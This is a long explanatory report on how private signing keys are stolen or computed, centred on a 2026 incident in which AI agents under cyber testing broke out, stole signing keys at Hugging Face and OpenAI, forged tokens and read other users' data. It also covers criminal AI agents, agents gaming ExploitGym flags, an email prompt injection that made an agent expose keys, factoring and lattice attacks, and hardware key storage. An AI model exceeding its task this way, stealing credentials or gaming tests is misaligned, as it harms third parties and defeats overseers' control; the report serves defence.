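The agents could use the token-signing key to make tokens instead of stealing them. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that a stolen signing key, unlike a stolen token, does not expire, and that the login system has no record of a forged token because it did not issue it. A service can still reject a correctly signed token that has expired, names a different service, or belongs to an account without the right permission. But the thief chooses the token's contents, so the first two checks are easy to pass.

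Encrypting the store of secrets protects it if someone steals the disk, but would not have kept the key from the agents. Amazon's cluster service, which encrypts such stores by default in current versions, decrypts an entry for anyone with permission to read it, and by then the agents were administrators.

Delinea wrote in August that the agents had only been seen using the forged tokens to read their own private datasets. But OpenAI later reported that on 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731-megabyte file from another user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another test of hacking ability. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate, since OpenAI had the agents' logs and no obvious reason to make the incident look worse.

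This key signed login tokens. It was not a certificate authority's key, so the agents could not have used it to issue certificates that browsers would accept. The connector gave them the CA certificates of the clusters it served, but those are public and contain no private key. The published accounts of the other incidents below do not describe the theft of a CA's private key either, but that is only weak evidence that such keys are safe. The agents at Hugging Face took what they could reach, and they would have had an internal CA's key too if one had been among the 136.

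### A second signing key, at OpenAI

The agents also stole a signing key from OpenAI. An internal server that supplied them with software packages used the key to sign administrators' tokens. In late June, a flaw in the server led it to sign an administrator's token for the agents, which gave them control without the key. OpenAI found this on 5 July and blocked it. On 13 July, agents used a different flaw to run their own code on the server, then read the key and copied it to an outside site.

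Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on another internal model found the stolen key. Earlier agents had left it in storage that anyone on the system could read, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents forged an administrator's token, which the server accepted. They then got tokens for the service where OpenAI kept other secrets. OpenAI noted that the agents didn't need to leave hidden software on the server, because they could make a new administrator's token at any time.

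The agents that used the key on 19 July were not the ones that had stolen it. Shutting down the agents that stole it would not have stopped the others from using it while it still worked.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had early warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out.

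At Hugging Face, several security tools produced signals during the attack, and an AI system that sorts alerts connected them. But it was a weekend, and the system did not raise the alert's severity or page the engineers on call. The security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still did not know which model was behind the attack.

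A day later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. The second theft led to the agents' discovery. An alert on 19 July about odd activity on the package server led OpenAI's staff to a set of stored files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in them. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The two companies then realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned that the agents were its own a week after their last recorded action at Hugging Face.

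Hugging Face also had to work out which credentials to replace. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Commercial AI models refused to help decode the rest because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It also replaced other secrets as a precaution.

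### What criminals have done

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes the most widely reported criminal case. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who probably wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of agents there, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected what they found. The Hacker News reported the result under the headline *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

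CyberInsider reports that the six hours covered building the system as well as launching it. They don't seem to include the original break-in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the agents fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator, and the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's network. The figure of "thousands of credentials" is not a count of private keys, and it is less surprising than it sounds, given how many secrets people leave where anyone can read them.

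In another case, on 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig watched an intruder take two cloud credentials from a badly protected data-analysis server and use them to fetch an SSH private key from Amazon's secrets store. The intruder copied a database within an hour of breaking in. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, Sysdig judged that an AI agent ran everything after the initial break-in. The owner had kept the key in a secrets store instead of a loose file, but this didn't protect it because the intruder had a credential that gave access to the store.

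On 9 November, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that the Israeli security company Check Point had found criminals abusing ARTEX agents to steal both. Stealing a certificate matters only if the private key comes with it, but the two are often in the same file, and people tend to call the pair a "signing certificate". With the private keys, the thieves could sign malware in another company's name, as Stuxnet's makers did. The report is a good reason to expect criminals to use agents to try to steal signing keys, but one case can't show how often they succeed.

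The evidence that an AI system did the work is stronger in some cases than in others. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage, but the announcement included no technical evidence that outsiders could check, and some independent researchers disputed it. A later case in Mexico is better supported because researchers recovered a forensic record. Check Point Research (2026) describes a single operator who used AI to break into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, which would normally take a team.

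Criminals also steal access to AI systems. A campaign called Bissa Scanner took login details for AI services from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, according to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026). Thieves can use these details to run capable models at the victims' expense. TeamPCP, the group whose malware searched software build systems for TLS and SSH keys, has newer malware that tampers with the workspaces of AI coding assistants, The Hacker News reports. These assistants often hold credentials for their work.

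### CERT-In's warning

AI agents have also left tests and used real credentials in cases other than the Hugging Face intrusion. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cyber security agency, warned that AI agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read personal and confidential data. None of the organisations noticed. CERT-In found out because the AI companies reviewed their own tests and voluntarily reported the cases (The Hacker News, *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing*, 2026).

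CERT-In did not name the companies or say how many there were. The agents got in with credentials that people had left in configuration files and public code, and through cloud accounts with too many permissions. Agents sometimes found the same exposed credential again and reused it in a separate operation. According to Delinea, Anthropic had already disclosed in the summer that three Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

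The advisory also covers a criminal campaign against Indian organisations, which CERT-In found through its own investigations. The attackers used publicly available hacking tools built on AI agents. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. When victims fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers came back within days and on a larger scale.

CERT-In recommends a search for exposed credentials much like the inventory described earlier. It adds that after replacing a credential, the owner should check from outside that the old one no longer works. Without that check, an owner may delete a key from a file but leave the key valid.

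### How capable the models are

Tests are a better guide than incidents to how often agents succeed, because failed attacks rarely become public. In the most recent government test, the AISI one described earlier, both Astra models took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber security risk.

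AISI measured control of a network, not theft of keys. But an intruder who controls a network can read most keys stored in files on it, so the result should worry anyone who keeps keys that way.

A model that can't plan a whole intrusion may still be able to finish one that another agent has started. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's harder network, but it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of its agents repeated an attack that a stronger agent had worked out and got temporary credentials for a server, but was denied access when it tried to read the cluster's stored secrets. Another took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset.

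ExploitGym, a rougher measure, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Models have therefore passed the other 700, or 78%, at least once, but a single model would probably pass a much smaller share in a single attempt. A pass is also not firm proof of an attack. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no check to catch this.

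Some of the 198 unsolved tasks are probably impossible, and the agents that got stuck were the ones that looked for another way, which helps explain why they went looking for keys. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI has since tested whether its ordinary safeguards would have made a difference. The instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging but preliminary. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it, and a single theft is enough to compromise a key.

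### Faster thieves, or a different problem?

Some people who have studied these cases think AI mainly adds speed, scale and persistence to old methods, and a lot of evidence supports this view. CERT-In called the weaknesses in both its sets of cases ordinary. Delinea thinks a human could have carried out the decisive steps at Hugging Face, and noze traces the worst of the damage to three common configuration mistakes. Human spies had forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key three years earlier. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

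Others think defenders must change their assumptions. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI has gone from helping attackers prepare operations to running them. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) quotes Lotem Finkelstein, who heads research at the company, as saying that defenders "can no longer assume a human is setting the pace". OpenAI adds that they should stop assuming an attack needs continuous human direction or goes one step at a time. Neither company is a neutral judge, since Check Point sells defences against such attacks and OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own accident as a problem everyone faces.

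The agents read the keys from settings and from stores with loose permissions, as thieves did before, so the first view is right about that step. It is less convincing about how the agents reached the keys, because they also found and used several software flaws that nobody had known about. Even an organisation that had installed every available update would have been exposed to those flaws.

The second view is stronger on timing. At Hugging Face, the agents logged in to the internal database six minutes after taking full control of a server. They read the entry with 136 keys sometime after 20:23 and had used one to join the private network by 21:23. At that speed, a person who investigates an alert before replacing a key will often be too late, and the alert at Hugging Face didn't page anyone.

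Obscurity also protects keys less against AI agents. A human intruder with 136 keys and a weekend to use them would probably try only the promising ones, but agents can try them all and continue after thousands of failures because each failed attempt takes so little effort. They would find keys like Larkfield's forgotten test key. Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune, described "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test".

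The two views differ on how safe a key is if no administrator can read it. If agents are only faster than people, such a key should be about as safe from agents as from people. The signing keys at Hugging Face and OpenAI can't show which view is right, because both were stored where an intruder with enough access could copy them.

### The claim that AI already causes most key theft

*AI-Driven Adaptive Adversaries and the Erosion of Cryptographic Trust* (Radanliev, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than either of these. According to its abstract, 82% of practitioners attribute the compromise of private keys to "AI-augmented optimisation and side-channel inference". Side-channel inference means working out a key from physical traces such as timing or power use. Radanliev also argues that keys are increasingly lost to this kind of attack rather than to mistakes, bad configuration or insiders.

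The study's evidence about practitioners comes from twenty expert interviews and three industry workshops. The 82% figure can't be a share of all twenty interviewees, since 16 of them would be 80% and 17 would be 85%. It could be 14 of 17 people, 9 of 11, or a share of a larger group that included workshop participants. If it were 14 of 17 people sampled at random from the profession, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 94%. But people who agree to be interviewed about AI and cryptography are unlikely to be a random sample.

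The main problem with the figure is that it measures opinion, which a bigger sample would not fix. To know that an AI system inferred a key from a side channel, someone has to investigate the theft and rule out simpler explanations. Microsoft had far more evidence than most victims and still could not say how attackers obtained its 2016 key. Radanliev deliberately did no laboratory work, so no experiment in the study shows an AI system recovering a key this way.

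The documented cases also count against Radanliev's view that exposed credentials and excessive permissions are becoming less important. CERT-In's cases began with those mistakes. At Hugging Face and OpenAI, and in the theft that Sysdig observed, the intruder got the key by reading it. The interviews may well be a fair record of what some experts fear, but they are not good evidence of how keys are lost. An owner who spent money on side-channel defences while leaving keys in readable files would be guarding against the less likely theft.

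## Whether AI can compute a private key instead of stealing it

In principle, anyone can compute a private key from the public key in its certificate, without breaking into anything. No one has publicly shown an AI system doing this to a properly generated key of a type and size in normal use. But that is less reassuring than it was in November 2026, because on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

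### Why factoring gives away an RSA key

In the toy example, the public exponent 3 undoes the private exponent 7 because remainders repeat. Successive powers of 4 leave remainders of 4, 16, 31, 25 and 1 when divided by 33, and then the cycle starts again. Since the fifth power leaves 1, so does the 20th, and the 21st leaves 4 again. Signing and then checking raises the message to the power 7 × 3 = 21, so the checker gets back the original message.

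As shown earlier, a thief who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can compute the 20 and then the 7. A thief who learned the 20 first could work backwards to the primes, because 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 is their sum, and only 3 and 11 add up to 14 and multiply to 33. Finding the 20 is therefore as hard as factoring the 33. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, points out that there might be another way to break RSA, but nobody has published one.

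The best factoring methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the modulus. For the modulus 33, 7² − 4² = 49 − 16 = 33, and because a difference of squares always splits into two factors, this gives (7 − 4) × (7 + 4) = 3 × 11. For large numbers, the fastest published method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which builds the squares from millions of smaller pieces. Thousands of processors can collect the pieces separately. They must then solve one very large system of equations to find which pieces multiply together into squares. This stage is harder to divide up because the processors must keep exchanging data.

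### The RSA-896 record

RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published so that people could test how hard factoring is. From February 2020 the largest one anyone had factored was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude. (Some of the names count decimal digits and others count bits, so RSA-896 is only slightly bigger than RSA-260.)

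*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two prime factors, which have 135 digits each. Anyone with a computer can multiply them and check that the product is RSA-896. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, puts the work at about 30 GPU-years, or what one graphics processor (GPU) could do in 30 years. The job took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, with an average of about 1,100 running at once. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $526,000, although *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the GPUs were otherwise idle.

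The gain came from adapting CADO-NFS, an existing program for the number field sieve, to run on GPUs, not from new mathematics. The record had stood for more than six years before people using AI broke it twice in a month, so AI does seem to have sped up the engineering. This is little evidence that AI could break keys of normal size, because the difficulty grows much faster than the number of bits.

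### How far away RSA-2048 is

For a modulus N, the work in the number field sieve grows roughly as

L(N) = exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm and (64/9)^(1/3) is about 1.923. For RSA-896, ln N is about 621 and ln ln N is 6.43, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.53 × 3.46 = 56.7. For a 2,048-bit modulus the exponent is 81.0. The ratio between the two amounts of work is e raised to the difference, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by 30 GPU-years gives about 10¹² GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need about a million years.

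| Size of modulus | Exponent | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 3,072 bits | 96.2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

A 1,024-bit key is no longer safe from a well-funded attacker. Computing one would take 2,048 GPUs a little over five months. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $16 million, which a criminal or a government might well pay for an old CA key.

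The figure for 2,048 bits is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and the estimate assumes that the equation-solving stage runs as efficiently on a much larger problem, which favors the attacker. Cook used a slightly different calculation and put RSA-2048 at roughly 10¹⁰ times the work of RSA-260. Better hardware wouldn't change the conclusion soon, since GPUs a thousand times as fast would still need a billion GPU-years.

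The estimate of 10¹² GPU-years depends mostly on nobody, human or AI, finding a much better algorithm for ordinary computers. If someone found one that cut the exponent for 2,048 bits by a third, from 81 to 54, a key of that size would immediately become easier to factor than RSA-896 was. Mathematicians already know a fast method for quantum computers, called Shor's algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that running it on RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), but no machine comes close. Cook notes that quantum computers so far can't factor even 21 without cheating.

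### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 an AI model found a better way to attack a different kind of key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard, but no production system used it.

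HAWK's keys depend on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid using long steps, and the private key describes it using short ones. An attacker tries to turn the long steps into short ones through lattice reduction, which works on one block of steps at a time. The time this takes grows exponentially with the block size required. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's grid. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a working secret key.

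CyberScoop says the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Strength here is an exponent, so halving 128 bits of strength would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times less. Doubling the key sizes could have restored that strength, but HAWK's small size was much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

The model worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000. Willison (2026) notes that the humans mainly contributed by telling it to keep going and to find something worth publishing. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, warns that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones, but adds that anyone can run code that recovers a key, which makes this result easier to trust than most. Anthropic's public code recovers keys only for HAWK-256, a smaller version.

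The break of HAWK shows that AI can find the kind of shortcut that the RSA estimate assumes nobody will find. It doesn't show that RSA is weak, since HAWK was a young design that fewer people had studied.

### What the lattice findings mean for ML-KEM and ML-DSA

NIST has already standardised two other schemes that use lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared secret, so it replaces the temporary keys in a TLS handshake. ML-DSA makes signatures, so it can replace the RSA or elliptic-curve key in a certificate. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind both.

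The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, the type that both standards use to keep their keys small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who assess such claims, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It concluded that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA the new attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either scheme. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, as Ferry notes in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* (2026).

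The finding still matters because the work grows more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Each structured piece of the lattice has a size n, and for a fixed number of pieces the attack takes about n^(log n) steps, leaving out constants. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises that from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the work grew exponentially, doubling n would double the exponent and raise it to 2¹²⁸. (The constants raise the actual number of steps above 2¹⁰⁰⁰.) So making the pieces bigger would add much less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get their higher security levels by using more pieces.

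Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The company said in its announcement that its results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and thinks the open question is whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break.

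The result also supports people who had warned that attacks might exploit the lattice's structure. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticised arguments for ML-KEM's safety, quoting the ML-KEM designers' statement that the best known attacks did not use this structure. Five months later an attack did use it, though with no practical effect. An owner about to move to ML-DSA should still do so, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the keys it would replace.

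### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected algorithms or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them outright.

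Outsiders mostly guess that the keys use 256-bit elliptic curves, especially one called P-256. An elliptic-curve private key is the number of times to add a starting point to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

The NSA advises organisations to look for several algorithms, including DSA, EdDSA and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and P-384 might be fine for now. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is "broken". Soghoian also reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic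 curves are affected.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one off its list doesn't mean it is insecure. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advice. Cryptographers also call a scheme broken when any attack beats its intended strength, even if that attack is impractical. An attack on P-256 that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would need 268 million times less computation but still be out of reach, whereas a large company could afford one that took 2⁷⁰ steps. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h accepts the inference that P-256 is weak but admits to having "no idea" how bad the weakness is.

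The guess about P-256 is probably right, since evidence from several sources supports it and nobody with knowledge of the discovery has denied it. The case against RSA is weaker. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap in its guidance, which would be strange advice if the agency knew of a serious attack on it. The two companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, which gives some indication of the urgency.

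### Badly generated keys

Anyone with a laptop can already compute some private keys using known mathematics, because faulty software or hardware generated them. *Is RSA broken?* presents AI agents with eight flawed RSA keys of 1,024 to 2,048 bits to crack and describes these challenges as achievable. The same site estimates that cracking a sound 2,048-bit key would take 10¹² GPU-years.

One fault leaves long runs of zeros in the modulus. This can happen if a program reserves space for a large random number but fills only part of it. For example, the primes 10,007 and 30,011 multiply to 300,320,077. The zeros keep the parts of the multiplication separate, so the product can be read as 3x² + 32x + 77, where x is 10,000. Anyone can use school algebra to factor that into (x + 7) × (3x + 11), which gives back the two primes. Real keys are longer, but enough zeros expose them in a similar way.

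Another fault is a shared prime. Two devices that create their keys when first switched on, before they have gathered much randomness, may choose the same prime. Suppose their moduli are 33 and 39. Dividing 39 by 33 leaves 6, dividing 33 by 6 leaves 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so 3 is a factor of both. The other factors are then 11 and 13. This method is more than 2,000 years old and finds the shared prime without factoring either number alone, in a fraction of a second even for numbers of 617 digits. Public certificate logs contain millions of moduli to compare.

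An owner can check for these faults using the public keys in the inventory.

1. Look for patterns in each modulus, such as long runs of zeros or a block that repeats. Test as well whether the two primes are too close together. For 10,403, the next square up is 102² = 10,404, which is larger by exactly 1², so the factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1.
2. Compare each key with published lists of known weak keys. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to the Debian operating system's copy of OpenSSL left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size on a given kind of machine, and anyone can generate them all.
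3. Look for common factors between each modulus and all the others in the inventory, and then between these and a large public collection. A device's twin may belong to another customer of the same manufacturer.
4. Look for the same public key on machines that should each have their own.
5. For DSA and the usual elliptic-curve signatures, compare signatures made with the same key. Each one needs a fresh secret random number, and if the signer uses one twice, anyone can compute the private key from the two signatures. The repetition is easy to spot because half of the signature stays the same. Hackers obtained Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3 this way in 2010.

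These checks find only faults that somebody has already described. A key from a predictable generator can look random, so the owner should also find out what software or device made each key. Public CAs have to refuse keys with several of the known faults, but internal CAs may not check at all. Renewing the certificate keeps the old key, so when a key fails a check, the owner has to generate a new one on a machine with a sound source of randomness. Leakage from security chips is a separate problem, since the attacker has to measure the device.

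### Choosing an algorithm

The table gives a reasonable choice for each type of signing key, given what was public in early December 2026.

| Key | What the evidence shows | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA, 1,024 bits | Within reach of a large GPU cluster | Replace it now |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | About 10¹² GPU-years by published methods | Keep only for certificates that expire soon |
| RSA, 3,072 bits, or P-384 | No known practical attack, but a quantum computer would break both | A stopgap where nothing newer works |
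| P-256 and Ed25519 | Unconfirmed reports of a weakness | Replace early, starting with CA and code-signing keys |
| ML-DSA | No practical attack of any kind | The default for new systems |
| SLH-DSA | Depends on hash functions instead of lattices | Roots and other keys that sign rarely |

Larger RSA keys are the easiest change, since nearly all software accepts them. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes factoring about four million times harder, according to the sieve formula. But larger keys help only against published methods and would do little against a quantum computer.

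ML-DSA protects against both, but its smallest signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. SLH-DSA's smallest is 7,856 bytes. Ferry reports that under 1% of the private keys GitGuardian observed in November were post-quantum, while 55% were RSA and 45% were elliptic-curve. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

CIRG also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. With a combined signature, the owner signs once with ML-DSA and once with another scheme such as RSA, and the relying party accepts the message only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. This is a useful safeguard while ML-DSA is fairly new and the older schemes are under suspicion, but it adds size and complexity. The protection fails if some relying parties accept either signature alone, because a forger can then attack the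 weaker scheme.

Anyone who can't convert everything at once should consider how long each key's signatures will be accepted. A web server's key only has to remain infeasible to compute until its certificate expires and relying parties stop accepting the key. A root CA's key, or one that signs updates for equipment that is hard to reach, may have to remain so for 20 years. Encrypted traffic is more urgent because an eavesdropper can record it today and decrypt it later, so Valsorda would introduce ML-KEM first. He adds that signatures, once a job for later, now need converting too.

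NIST planned to discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 in the systems it governs. But Soghoian reports that on 3 December NIST said it would soon issue a faster timetable.

The best argument for being able to change algorithms quickly is that no one can be sure today's choice will last. HAWK went from serious candidate to withdrawn design in a day. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers this ability a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. It requires software that reads the choice of algorithm from a setting, key storage devices that can support new algorithms, and relying parties that can learn to accept a new algorithm before the signer switches. Relying parties must also be able to stop accepting the old algorithm, or a thief who can compute the old key will go on using it.

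Larkfield could find out by trying it on a real system. It could start with its login-token key, which ranks near the top of its list, because it runs both the service that signs the tokens and the services that check them. It would have much less freedom with its web server's key, which can use only algorithms that public CAs issue certificates for and its customers' browsers accept.

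## Keeping keys in hardware that does not release them

A sound algorithm stops an intruder from computing a key, but not from copying one out of a readable file. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Qihoo 360 all lost keys that were stored where someone with enough access could copy them. The usual remedy is a hardware-bound key, which a chip or device creates internally and uses to sign on request without releasing it. An intruder who takes over the computer can still request signatures but can't copy the key.

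A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that keeps one computer's keys and does not release them. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, often a box in a locked rack, that does the same for a whole organisation. Smart cards, USB security keys and the protected chips in phones also work this way.

AI agents make readable keys riskier because an agent can usually read every file that its user can, so anyone who controls what the agent does can get the keys as well. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, instructions planted in an email caused OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, to expose private keys in under five minutes.

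### Creating a key inside a device

Someone who needs a certificate for a hardware-bound key goes through five steps.

1. Create the key inside the device. A program asks for a new key pair, usually through a standard interface called PKCS#11. The device generates the pair, keeps the private key, and returns the public key with a handle, which is a number that refers to the private key but contains no part of it.
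2. Mark the key as non-exportable. The request includes settings that forbid the device to release the key. They have to be right from the start, because someone could have copied a key that was exportable for even one day. Devices that use PKCS#11 keep a record of whether a key has ever been exportable and whether the device itself generated it.
3. Obtain an attestation, a signed statement by the device about the new key. It contains the public key and the settings from step 2. The device signs it with a separate key that the manufacturer has certified.
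4. Have the CA check the attestation before it issues the certificate. The CA follows the chain of signatures up to the manufacturer's root, much as a browser does for a website. It also checks that the public key in the attestation is the one in the certificate request. Otherwise an applicant could send a genuine attestation for one key and get a certificate for another that is in a file.
5. Sign through the handle. The program sends the device a hash of the message and the handle, and gets back a signature. The private key never enters the computer's memory.

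The attestation matters because software can imitate the other steps. Sambrook and Sovio developed their system on SoftHSM, a program with the same interface as an HSM but no special hardware, then switched to a real TPM by changing one line of configuration. A program that signs through handles may therefore not be using any security hardware. SoftHSM can also label a key non-exportable, but it can't produce an attestation that leads back to a chip manufacturer.

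### Keys that started out in software

Most devices can also import an existing key. The device protects its own copy but not any others. The original file may still be in a backup, and an intruder who copied it before the import can keep using it. Sambrook and Sovio accept imported keys in their design but note that only keys generated on the device get the strongest guarantee. An owner moving to hardware should therefore generate a new key on the device, get a new certificate, and have the old certificate revoked.

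The main argument for importing a key is that a key with only one copy is lost if the device breaks. A web server's owner can get another certificate within minutes, but losing a root CA's key could mean changing the settings on every machine that accepts the root. HSM makers deal with this by letting one HSM encrypt a key so that only another of the owner's HSMs can decrypt it. The key never appears in readable form outside the hardware, but the second HSM needs the same protection as the first.

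A device can also generate weak keys. The ROCA flaw, described below, affected keys that certain chips generated themselves, and would not have affected keys generated by good software and then imported. This is a reason to test new keys, but not much of a reason to import them in general, because thieves copy files far more often than they exploit faulty chips.

### Choosing a device

The prices and speeds in this table are rough and vary a lot between models.

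| Device | Cost | Signatures per second | Typical certification | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPM | Included in most business computers | About 10 | Common Criteria EAL4+ | The chip maker |
| Smart card or USB security key | $20 to $100 | About 10 | FIPS 140 Level 2, or EAL5+ and above | The chip maker, the card or key maker, and whoever carries it |
| Phone enclave | Included in the phone | 10 to 100 | Varies by model | The phone maker, which also writes the software |
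| HSM | Under $1,000 for a small USB model, often $10,000 or more for a network one | Hundreds to tens of thousands | FIPS 140 Level 3 | The HSM maker and the owner's administrators |
| Cloud key service | A few dollars a month per key, plus a small fee per signature | Hundreds or more, up to the provider's limit | FIPS 140 Level 3 | The provider, and everyone who can change permissions on the account |

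FIPS 140 is a US government standard with four levels. At Level 2, tampering has to leave visible traces, and at Level 3 the device must also resist it. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories examine a product. Its EAL grades, from 1 to 7, indicate how thorough the examination was, so a product with a high grade can still have flaws.

Some hardware is too slow for keys that sign often. Suppose all 40,300 people who use Larkfield's login system log in between 8:00 and 8:30 a.m. The device holding the login-token key then has to make about 22 signatures a second (40,300 ÷ 1,800 seconds), which is too many for one TPM. Larkfield would need a cloud key service or an HSM. Its code-signing key might be used for only a few signatures a week, so a $100 USB key in a safe would be fast enough.

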